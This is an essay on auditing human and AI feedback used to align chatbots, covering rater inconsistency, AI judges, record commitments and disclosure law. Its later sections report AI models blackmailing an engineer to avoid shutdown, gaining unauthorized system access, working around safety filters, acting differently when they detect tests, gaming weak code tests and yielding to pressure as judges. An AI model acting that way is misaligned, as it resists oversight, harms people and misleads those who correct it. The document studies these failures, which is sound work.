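Some ratings don't reflect a stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people in PRISM who had scored the same exchange more than once. One participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, a rater gave 100 points for harm to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version.

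These were extreme cases, but smaller inconsistencies were common. On pairs of harmful requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 17 percent of the scores differed by more than 30 points. For 18.6 percent of the requests, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful.

The less consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the others, so a reward model trained on everyone's ratings might be too lenient. The scale could explain some of this difference, however, because a rater who gives nearly everything 100 points will look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues have not shown that removing inconsistent raters makes a trained model safer.

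Raters' demographic background, politics and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have avoided it by choosing different kinds of people. But a developer could detect it by asking raters some questions twice. The vendor in the hypothetical medical job instead discards raters who disagree too often with the majority. This check removes people whose opinions are unusual but consistent, and it can keep an erratic rater who happens to side with the majority.

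Raters' written explanations are also weak evidence of why they chose an answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then justify the choice. In 200 cases, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They failed to notice 91 percent of the time, and some praised features that only the rejected answer had. The original choices may have been sound, but an auditor who reads the Nairobi rater's short explanations shouldn't assume that they record her actual reasons.

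Wu also tested how bad labels affect a reward model by reversing some of the labels in a public collection. Reversing a tenth of them lowered the model's accuracy in choosing between two answers by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the two answers' rewards shrank much faster, halving when 16 percent of the labels were reversed for a small model and when 33 percent were reversed for a larger one.

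With half of the labels reversed, picking whichever of up to 64 answers the reward model scored highest was no better than picking at random. Yet the top score kept rising with more answers to choose from, so a developer that watched only those scores would have thought the model was improving.

Labeling errors affected the model most when the two answers were hard to tell apart. When Wu reversed the hardest 30 percent of labels, the small reward model changed its preference in 40 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent when the easiest 30 percent were reversed. An overall agreement rate would not show this difference, so the most useful quality figure for an auditor would be how often raters repeated their own choice on difficult items.

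### Confident tone, flattery and length

Raters also reward qualities that have little to do with correctness. Wen and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. In PRISM, longer answers scored higher, while refusals such as "Sorry I cannot engage" scored lower. These and other features of style explained only about 6 percent of the variation in scores, but training can amplify a small, steady preference. Unless labeling instructions specify when a refusal is right, ordinary raters will tend to teach a model to refuse less.

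Careless labeling seems to make the bias towards length worse. As Wu reversed more labels, the correlation between the reward model's scores and the length of the answer rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed. A reward model that can't learn much else from its labels may still learn to favor length, which is easy to measure.

An auditor can find these faults without labeling records by asking the finished chatbot whether it agrees with a series of false opinions and counting how often it does. The records add a likely cause and sometimes help her decide what to test. For example, if raters were told to reward a warm and confident manner, she would have good reason to test medical answers for false certainty.

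### Whether people did the rating

A data worker who is paid a fixed amount per task to pick the better of two answers can save time by pasting both into a chatbot and submitting its choice. The vendor's file would look the same as if the worker had chosen. The developer might then train its model on the preferences of a competitor's model while believing it had bought human judgment.

Some developers give labelers suggestions from a model. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model that handles images and text, describes labelers who compared several answers on a five-level scale. Before they started, ByteDance's latest reward models ranked the answers to give the labelers "initial guidance". This saves time, but a labeler who simply accepts the suggested ranking passes on the reward models' mistakes as human judgments.

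Wu's participants rarely noticed that they were defending the wrong answer, so raters may also overlook a bad suggestion, though Wu did not test this. A developer could resolve this question by disclosing how often its raters changed the suggested order. If they changed it in only 2 percent of cases, calling the data "human-annotated" would overstate their role.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2022, and what researchers proposed in 2023

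OpenAI once published much of this information without being legally required to. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) included a voluntary survey of 21 labelers, who had a range of ethnicities and nationalities but were "more likely to be White and American". Two years later, the InstructGPT paper named the two suppliers through which OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors, Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. It also stated that the model reflected the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and OpenAI's own researchers, rather than human values in general.

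By contrast, OpenAI earned only one of the twelve points for data acquisition in Stanford's 2025 transparency index. InstructGPT still led to a very successful product despite OpenAI's earlier openness, although OpenAI had fewer competitors in 2022 who could learn from its methods.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) proposed making such disclosure a general practice. It listed the details that companies should give to the public or to auditors when they use RLHF for high-stakes applications. The table compares the items about ratings and reward models with what Ouyang and colleagues had already published.

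| Proposed disclosure | Problem it could reveal | Published for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer chose and trained raters | Malicious, unrepresentative or unqualified raters | A screening test, training and written instructions |
| How it chose the examples to rate | Missing topics, or data that outsiders have tampered with | Mostly customers' requests, at most 200 per customer |
| The type of feedback | Ratings that carry too little information | Rankings of four to nine answers |
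| Quality checks and agreement between raters | Careless or inconsistent work | Labelers agreed 73 percent of the time |
| The reward formula and the treatment of disagreement | Minority opinions treated as errors | The formula |
| Tests of the reward model | Rewards for bad answers | Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar labelers |

The list also covers the data used in the first stage of training, tests of the finished model, audits, and plans for correcting failures after release. Casper and colleagues would let the company disclose details privately to auditors if publishing them could help others copy dangerous capabilities.

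The list omits wages and vendors' names. Casper and colleagues criticize the pay of Kenyan workers as unfair, but in a separate passage. The list was meant to make RLHF safer, and it would be of little use to a union. It also predates most of the experiments described here, which would justify adding how often raters repeated their own choices, what they could see on the screen, and whether a machine had ranked the answers first.

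### When a model does the rating

If AI feedback has replaced most human raters, facts about those raters matter less. Like a human rater, an AI judge works from written instructions. Under one widely used set, reprinted in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the judge must consider accuracy and depth and must not let an answer's length influence it.

A program can replace the human rater by checking a mathematical answer or running a piece of code, then rewarding the model if the answer or code passes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human preferences may become less important as developers adopt such methods, but argue that people's ratings remain central to safety training, personalization and model evaluation, and that human judgments still determine what counts as acceptable.

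Google and OpenAI confirm in legal filings that people still do some of the labeling, but don't reveal how much. The Seed1.5-VL report describes both human comparisons and preferences generated by rules. It adds that one popular method, inserting errors into good answers to create bad ones, often produces reward models that don't work well on other material.

The share of labels made by people would be a poor measure of their influence. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million comparisons. People made 20,000 of them, and an AI judge made the rest by following two pages of principles. A list of labeling vendors would cover only 2 percent of the comparisons. But if the developer used those 20,000 to choose the judge and correct its principles, they also affected the other 980,000. Similarly, a pharmacist who writes one grading criterion may influence a model's medical answers more than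 a thousand raters do.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, human and AI labelers did better together than either did alone. The AI labelers used the same guidelines as the human ones and were most accurate when guided by verified human judgments. An auditor of such a system would need to know about the people, the guidelines and the AI labelers.

AI judges also have weaknesses. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models almost always objected. But when Wu first asked only for a choice, without reasons, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim rose from 1.5 percent to 52 percent. Under explicit pressure to change its mind, the typical model gave in 91 percent of the time. Newer models may resist better, and a judge in a training system normally isn't challenged on its verdict. The results are more worrying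 for systems in which several models debate an answer before one of them rates it.

Automatic grading can fail in the same way as hurried human rating. In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs. The reward depended only on whether each program passed its two simplest tests, and no one rated the programs during training. Ten programming students then had ten minutes to judge each program. Their approval rate was 14 percentage points higher than for programs written before the training, though the programs were hardly more often correct. The students accepted 48 percent of the faulty programs, up from 30 percent. Chandna and colleagues found cut-off text in this experiment too, in about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not rerun it. A law that required disclosure only of human labeling would not have covered the two tests, the most important fact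 about how this model learned.

AI feedback is easier to audit than human feedback in one respect. An auditor with access to the AI judge and its exact instructions could change one sentence of the instructions, rerun all the comparisons and count how many verdicts change. A rater in Nairobi can't realistically repeat last year's 5,000 comparisons under different instructions.

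## Whether outsiders could check claims about how a model was aligned

An auditor can learn a good deal about a model from labeling records, but only if the records are genuine and complete. She also needs to know what kind of claim she is checking, because each kind requires different evidence, held by different people. A developer might say that doctors rated its chatbot's answers, that it trained the chatbot on published principles, or that the chatbot refuses to help with poisons.

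### Claims about people, process and results

Anthropic's recent documents include all three kinds of claim. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the 2025 system card for Claude 4, which makes a claim about people by listing "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 omits these services and contractors from its short description of the training data, but says elsewhere that workers on labeling platforms choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. It adds that Anthropic's procurement contracts set out its wellness standards for these workers, so an auditor could ask to see those contracts.

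In the same card, Anthropic writes that the later stages of training aimed to bring the model's behavior into line with Claude's constitution, the company's published statement of how Claude should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) makes a much more specific claim about training, that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models Anthropic trained on a particular set of invented ethical traps.

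Claims about results vary just as much in precision. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes Fable 5 as "made safe for general use" and reports that the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. The 5 percent figure is either right or wrong, but nobody can test whether the model is safe until Anthropic specifies what it would count as unsafe.

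| Kind | Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Doctors rated the medical answers (invented) | Medical licenses matched to rater numbers | Ratings from people without a license | Vendor, subcontractor, raters |
| People | Labeling platforms follow wellness standards (Anthropic) | Contracts, and workers who received the support | Workers who never received it | Developer, platforms, workers |
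| Process | Training aimed at the values in the constitution (Anthropic) | Dated instructions and samples of training data | Instructions that contradict the constitution | Developer |
| Process | Only two released models trained on the traps (Kutasov and colleagues) | Complete training records for every released model | One other model's training file with the traps in it | Developer |
| Results | Safeguards trigger in under 5 percent of sessions (Anthropic) | Usage logs | Usage logs | Developer |
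| Results | The model refuses a type of request | Many refusals in outside tests | Tests in which it complies | Anyone with access |

A developer can be honestly wrong about the workers, because the subcontractor hires them and the developer may only be repeating what its vendor said. It has less excuse for being wrong about the process, because it holds those records itself.

### Contracts, instructions and interviews

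Suppose the developer in the hypothetical medical job announces that doctors made all 50,000 comparisons. An auditor could start with the developer's contract with the American vendor and the vendor's contract with the Nairobi firm. If the Nairobi contract requires only fluent English speakers, she has reason to doubt the claim before looking at any ratings. Even if both contracts require doctors, they show only what the companies promised each other, so she still has to compare the firm's staff list with the official register of doctors.

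Next she would compare the labeling instructions with the developer's published principles. She would need every dated version, including the one raters saw, because the vendor shortened the original. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT labelers opposite priorities for training and for evaluation, so even an authentic version can be misleading on its own.

Interviews can reveal work that is missing from the files. The auditor should pick some raters at random from the payroll and find others through unions or worker groups, in case the payroll is incomplete. The most useful questions are about facts, such as how many comparisons a rater did per shift and whether the patient's list of medicines was on the screen. Asking raters why they preferred an answer is less useful, because most of Wu's participants defended choices they had not made.

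The raters would need a written release from confidentiality agreements like Sama's to talk to outsiders. Even then, a rater who had pasted her tasks into a chatbot might lose her job by admitting it, so denials from several raters would be weak evidence that nobody did it.

### What 300 random records can reveal

An auditor doesn't have to read all 50,000 comparisons. If a share p of the records break a rule and she draws n at random, the chance that she draws at least one bad record is:

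P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If people who weren't doctors made 500 of the comparisons, p is 1 percent. The chance that a random sample of 300 records includes at least one of those comparisons is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

| Share of bad records | Chance that 300 records include one | Records needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
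| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

These figures would be almost the same for a pool of five million records, so a large developer can't reasonably object that it has too much data to audit. A sample of 300 clean records makes it unlikely that more than about 1 percent of the pool is bad, but it doesn't prove that the whole pool is clean.

The auditor also has to recognize bad records. If she notices only half of the bad records she reviews, her chance of finding one in the example falls from 95 to 78 percent. Checking a license number is easy, but deciding whether a rating followed a vague rule about "helpfulness" may be hard.

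Auditors need to sample rare but important records separately. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 comparisons concern overdoses, and raters broke the safety rule in 200 of those. A random sample of 300 from the whole pool would include only about six overdose questions and give the auditor a 70 percent chance of finding a violation. If she drew just 14 records from the overdose questions, her chance would be 96 percent.

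### Records missing from the pool

The arithmetic holds only if the auditor samples from all the records. If the developer removes the 500 bad comparisons before handing over the file, p becomes zero and so does the auditor's chance of finding one. She could read all 49,500 remaining records and wrongly conclude that only doctors had done the work.

To catch this, she needs a count from a source other than the file. If the vendor's invoice was for 50,000 comparisons and the file contains 49,500, she can ask for the other 500. They may be missing for an innocent reason, since this vendor discards ratings from people who disagree too often with the majority. She should ask for the discarded records as well and sample them separately.

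A developer can also leave out a whole vendor, perhaps because a different team hired it. The auditor's files won't include that vendor's ratings, but the developer's accounts should show the payments. Interviews can reveal the omission too, for example if a rater in Manila describes working on the project but the file lists nobody from the Philippines.

### Committing to the records in advance

A developer could also alter its records after a journalist or regulator starts asking questions. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard program computes from a file, makes such changes detectable. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the original's code.

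1. When labeling ends, the developer computes the hash of the complete ratings file.
2. It publishes the hash, which doesn't reveal the ratings.
3. Months later, it gives the file to an auditor.
4. The auditor computes the hash again. If it matches the published one, nobody has changed the file since that date.

The developer can avoid handing over the whole file by using a Merkle tree. To build one, the developer hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it publishes. The auditor then picks 300 record numbers at random. For each one, the developer supplies the record and 16 other hashes, which are enough to recompute the published hash and prove that the record belongs to the original 50,000. The developer must add random characters to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short record and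 confirm the guess from its hash.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the records were true or complete when they were hashed. The developer could delete the 500 bad comparisons first and hash what was left. Publishing a hash every week during the project would make this harder, because the developer would have to falsify its records before knowing what it would later want to claim. The vendor could also deposit a hash of the file it delivered. If the developer's file has a different hash, one of the companies has to explain what changed.

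### Linking the records to the model

A developer might disclose a complete and accurate file but train the model on a different one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the idea of a "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure that lets a developer show a verifier which data produced a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Training typically starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. In one method for checking a developer's account of training, the developer commits to the seed before training, so it can't search afterward for a seed that makes a false account look right.

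Another method uses snapshots of the model from different moments in training. A model predicts a record unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades, so a verifier with these snapshots can test whether the developer used a record when it says it did. In experiments, these procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every attack known from earlier research on proving that a developer did the training it reported.

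RLHF would complicate such a check, because the ratings affect the chatbot only through the reward model. A verifier would have to confirm that the reward model was trained on the ratings and that the chatbot was trained with that reward model. She would also need the snapshots, which a developer would give only to someone it trusted to keep them secret.

None of this could confirm a claim about who rated the answers. Reward models are typically trained on the question, the two answers and the rater's choice. The same choice changes the model in the same way whether a pharmacist or a law student makes it, so the auditor can learn which of them did the rating only from licenses, payslips and interviews.

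### Accurate records and unexpected behavior

Even if every check succeeds and the auditor knows exactly who rated what and how the developer used the ratings, she can't be sure how the model will behave. The clearest evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who studied fictional tests in which a model acting on its own can reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude 4 models sometimes used such means.

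They think the main cause of the blackmail was a gap in the training. Most of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of ordinary chats, none of which showed the model using tools to carry out a task. Anthropic could truthfully have said that it had trained Claude 4 on human feedback to be helpful, honest and harmless, but no one could have predicted the blackmail from that statement.

The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved on three of these tests.

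| Extra training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the assistant acts properly | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the assistant is more likely to discuss its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| About three times as many of those cases | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

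For the training that gave 15 percent, an AI judge had screened about 10,000 examples to make sure the assistant behaved properly in each. An auditor who checked 300 of them for bad behavior would probably have found none, yet the training barely helped. The two versions of the advice data would also be hard to tell apart in a public summary, since both consist of conversations about ethical dilemmas, but one left the model misbehaving 19 times as often as the other.

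AI models wrote these examples, so no list of labeling vendors would have covered them.

Training on the test-like cases reduced misbehavior on the tests they resembled but not on separate automated audits. The advice data had only 3 million tokens (word fragments), compared with 85 million in the largest set of test-like cases, but it gave the best overall result on an older version of the audit.

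In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values, but an auditor who examined only the fine-tuning records would have found no difference in how they were trained. In *Emergent Misalignment*, an experiment summarized by the research training program MATS, a model trained only to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice and say that AI should enslave humans. A reviewer checking the training data for hateful or dangerous opinions would have found only code.

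In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. He reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The advice data is not the only exception. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these faults already had public benchmarks, so the agents knew what to fix and could measure their progress. An auditor can't assume that good training data will have prevented a fault that nobody has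 thought to measure.

### What direct testing shows

Outsiders can often check a claim about results without the developer's help. If a developer says its chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, a tester can ask 300 times in different words. If the chatbot complies 1 percent of the time, she has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, by the same formula as before. Researchers can also test models from different companies without seeing their training records. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

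Very rare behavior is harder to catch. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. An outsider would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing behavior that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, and would have to recreate the conditions in which it occurs.

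A model may also refuse a request for reasons other than its alignment training. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards passed questions on some sensitive topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a careful answer about hacking might have been the result of those safeguards. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the standing safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website. A tester therefore needs to know which version she is testing and which safeguards and instructions are applied to it.

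Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses this problem in a Claude Sonnet model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In another experiment, AI agents with the tool could work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. It needs access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can use it on models with public weights but would need Anthropic's permission to use it on Claude.

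Training records can make behavioral tests more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a near-zero blackmail rate in testing, but Anthropic had trained it on invented cases much like the test. In unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. An outsider with only the test score would have overestimated how well Anthropic had aligned Sonnet 4.5, but could have learned from the training records to choose a different test.

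Records can also help explain a failure afterward. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests run without their cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and another that the UK AI Security Institute reported, to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Reviewers could learn from logs what the models did, but would probably need training data to find out why Anthropic's training had not prevented it.

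### The cost of a false claim

No American law deals specifically with false statements about who labeled a model's training data. The broadest law that could apply is the ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A false claim that doctors had trained a medical chatbot could well meet that test. A false claim about raters' pay is less certain to meet it, because the FTC would have to show that customers cared what raters earned.

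The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported the inquiry in September, when both companies were under scrutiny over previously undisclosed security incidents. The FTC then sent each company a 50-page demand for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. In late October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

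Neither report mentions data labeling, and an investigation doesn't establish that anyone lied. But the inquiry shows that the FTC can demand documents that a developer would refuse to give a researcher. It could use the same power to obtain labeling contracts and instructions if it suspected a claim about them was false. The immediate penalty might be small, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order against the company first, then can seek fines if the company violates that order.

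Some narrower laws have larger penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Anthropic's September card lists among the laws the company follows, prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That could cover a false report about a test for weapons knowledge, but probably not an invented panel of pharmacists. In the EU, a developer that gives the AI Office misleading information in response to a formal request can be fined up to the same maximum as one that breaks the AI Act's transparency rules. If a company has gone public, as Anthropic did in November, its investors can sue over materially false statements in the documents it filed to sell its shares.

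The closest precedent for claims about working conditions is a California lawsuit in which Marc Kasky, an activist, accused Nike of making false statements about the treatment of workers in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the state's supreme court ruled that such statements could count as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection when it is misleading. Nike settled for $1.5 million the next year, and no court decided whether its statements were false. In 2004, after the case ended, California began requiring private plaintiffs in such suits to have lost money.

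All of these laws are easier to apply to a precise claim than to a vague one. If a developer says that 300 licensed doctors rated its chatbot's answers, a regulator can count the licenses. Anthropic's statement that its labeling platforms share its belief in fair pay would be much harder to disprove, because the company doesn't define fair pay.

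## What a disclosure rule could require, and the objections

A legislature could require developers to give figures that someone can check instead of phrases such as "fair pay". It could also have developers send the records to an inspector instead of publishing them, make vendors tell raters whom they work for, or hold developers liable for harm at their vendors. The table compares five designs. The penalties in it are only typical or plausible examples.

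| Design | What the developer provides | Who receives it | Who checks it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative statement | A yearly text in its own words | The public | A director signs it, but nobody tests it | Court order |
| Fixed public form | Vendors, countries, headcount, pay ranges, share of human and AI feedback, labeling instructions | The public | An agency looks for blanks; unions and reporters look for errors | Fines for blank or false entries |
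| Confidential file | Contracts, payrolls, every version of the instructions, samples of ratings | A regulator or approved auditor | The recipient, by sampling | Fines; a published adverse finding |
| Notice to workers | The client's name, the purpose of the work, an address for complaints | Each data worker | Workers and labor inspectors | A fixed payment to each worker who got no notice |
| Due diligence duty with liability | Action against harm, and a yearly account of it | The regulator and the public | The regulator and the courts | Fines, and damages for injured workers |

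A law can combine these. For example, a regulator could demand a confidential file to back up a public form.

### One developer under two rules

Rowan is an invented American company that sells a medical chatbot to hospitals. Under a narrative rule, it could publish this for 2026: "Rowan respects human rights throughout its supply chain. We choose labeling partners who value their workers, and medical experts help us make our answers safe. This year we reviewed our partners and found no modern slavery."

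Under a fixed form, it would have to publish this:

| Field | Rowan's entry for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vendors | Larch, a US platform; Hazel, a US outsourcing firm, which subcontracts to Fern in Kenya |
| Data workers | 600 in Kenya, 150 in the Philippines, 50 in the United States |
| Hourly pay, lowest to highest | Kenya $1.60 to $3.10; Philippines $1.10 to $6; United States $18 to $140 |
| Comparisons of medical answers | 50,000 by people, 950,000 by an AI judge |
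| Qualifications | Doctors made 2,000 of the human comparisons |
| Labeling instructions | Three dated versions, as raters saw them, without four pages on dangerous requests |

Both documents are true, but their readers learn very different things.

| Reader | From the statement | From the form |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital buying the chatbot | Medical experts had some role | Doctors made 4 percent of the human comparisons and 0.2 percent of the total |
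| An auditor | Almost nothing she can test | Counts to compare with invoices, and instructions to compare with Rowan's published principles, but no ratings to sample |
| A rater at Fern | Nothing about her job | Rowan is one of Fern's clients and some colleagues earn nearly twice the lowest rate, but not whether her current project is for Rowan |

A developer could mislead readers most easily about pay. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes Brazilians who checked posts for Meta through the vendor Appen. They received $3.50 for each hour they completed, and in many cases nothing. If a disclosure form asked for the hourly rate, the developer could report $3.50. Asking for total pay divided by all hours worked would produce a lower figure.

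Under Partnership on AI's draft template, developers would report what share of their data workers they hire directly, contract, or reach through an outsourcing firm or platform. They would also report where the workers live, how they set the workers' pay, and whether it covers time spent on training and finding tasks. The template includes no question about wage amounts or vendor names, so Rowan could complete it without revealing that someone in the Philippines earns $1.10 an hour.

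### Files, notices and liability

An auditor could use a confidential file to check the entries on the public form. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) suggests that developers ask vendors how they check their pay rates, for instance by timing a trial run that includes reading the instructions. Suppose Fern pays 30 cents per comparison and assumes that each takes six minutes, which comes to $3 an hour. If the trial shows that a comparison takes ten minutes, the rater earns $1.80 an hour. An auditor could catch the error from the trial results, which would not be on the public form.

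The public would have to trust the auditor, though. If a regulator never published its findings, the hospital and the rater would know no more than before.

The simplest design is notice to workers. Before starting, the rater at Fern would read something like "You are comparing answers for a medical chatbot made by Rowan", along with an address for complaints. Dias found a project called "Spoofy Doo" that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage for an unknown buyer. She also cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism report that African gig workers had unknowingly helped the US military through Appen. Those workers might have refused the job if they had known its purpose, and a report published a year later would come too late for them to do so.

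A developer could reply that raters who know the client may favor its model. The developer can avoid this by naming the client but hiding which model produced each answer. The notice would also have to override confidentiality agreements, because it is of little use to a rater who can't tell her union the client's name.

A due diligence duty goes furthest. As Keri Lloyd of the consultancy Article One Advisors describes it in *Human Layer of AI* (Runyon, 2025), the developer traces the subcontractors, documents how workers fare two and three levels down the supply chain, and checks whether its own deadlines and payment terms push vendors to cut corners. If it finds harm, the remedies include back pay and medical care. Contracts would divide the cost of audits and mental-health support between developer and vendor.

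Liability would also narrow the gap that GIZ describes between who profits from data work and who is legally accountable for it, whereas a public form would only reveal that gap.

### Who supports which design

Shen and colleagues call for detailed facts about data work, which suggests using the fixed form, while Casper and colleagues would send sensitive details about human feedback to auditors. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who studies data work, argues for notice to workers. She told Dias that "all workers should know who they are working for".

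Partnership on AI has mostly promoted voluntary steps. Its *Protecting AI's Essential Workers* sets out a five-step path, and the fourth step is to publish transparency reports. In 2025 Partnership on AI also publicly supported due diligence based on risk and human rights, while the EU was still negotiating changes to its directive.

Silva, writing for SOMO, calls for more than disclosure. She wants developers to reveal which labeling services they use and under what conditions, and to carry out due diligence. She also wants governments to apply labor law to data workers whatever their contracts call them, and to use public purchasing to press companies for openness.

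Unions and workers tend to ask for bargaining power and pay before they ask for disclosure reports. Workers in Dublin at Covalen, whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike in January 2026, demanding union recognition, higher wages, and better leave and redundancy terms.

The main alternative to disclosure is now an international treaty. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted Convention 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the convention covers online tasks including data labeling. It requires platforms to pay workers on time and explain any deductions. Workers can bargain collectively whether or not they are employees. If software suspends them or withholds their pay, they can ask for a written explanation and a review involving a person.

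The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. The United States voted against it and the UK abstained. In *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, Littler, a law firm for employers, considers American ratification unlikely but expects dozens of other countries to ratify. Even in those countries, the treaty guarantees a minimum wage only to employees. It also may not cover outsourcing firms such as Sama, which don't run platforms.

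Industry's position is easier to judge from related disputes than from statements about labeling. During the ILO talks, employers' representatives argued for more flexible and less prescriptive rules. When asked about its labeling vendors, Amazon referred Silva to supply chain standards it applies to all suppliers. xAI is suing to avoid publishing even a general summary of its training data.

### Trade secrets

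Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The objection has some merit for labeling. Google reportedly ended $150 million worth of business with Scale AI to keep its plans from Meta. If Rowan suddenly reported 400 chemists among its raters, competitors could guess what it was building.

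But a court is unlikely to accept that everything about training data is secret. The judge who ruled against xAI in March agreed that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide for lawyers, reports that the company's "generalized, abstract" claims counted against it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that a company must identify its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field.

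The case for secrecy is much stronger for some fields on Rowan's form than for others. Silva found 30 vendors in public sources, so competitors can probably find them too. It is hard to see what a competitor would gain from knowing the lowest wage in Kenya. The case is strongest for labeling instructions, because a rival could copy them. A law could let developers publish the instructions a year late and give the current version only to an auditor.

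### Compelled speech

American companies can also object that a disclosure law forces them to speak. The best guide to how a court would treat such a law is a November 2026 decision on two California climate laws by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Farm Bureau Federation were among the groups that sued (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, Reuters).

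Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that California can, for now, make large companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The Ninth Circuit treated these as facts connected with business transactions, which a state can fairly easily require companies to disclose. It held that requiring companies to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, or to publish an assessment of their climate risks, probably violates the First Amendment.

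By the same reasoning, a state could probably require a developer to disclose the facts closest to its own business, such as which vendors it pays, what instructions it writes and how much AI feedback it uses. Wages at a Kenyan subcontractor look more like suppliers' emissions. The court doubted that companies could report those accurately, since they would have to collect the figures from others or estimate them from industry averages. Wages may be easier to defend on that point because Fern has a payroll. But the court also thought suppliers' emissions were too remote from investors' decisions, and a judge could think the same of a rater's pay.

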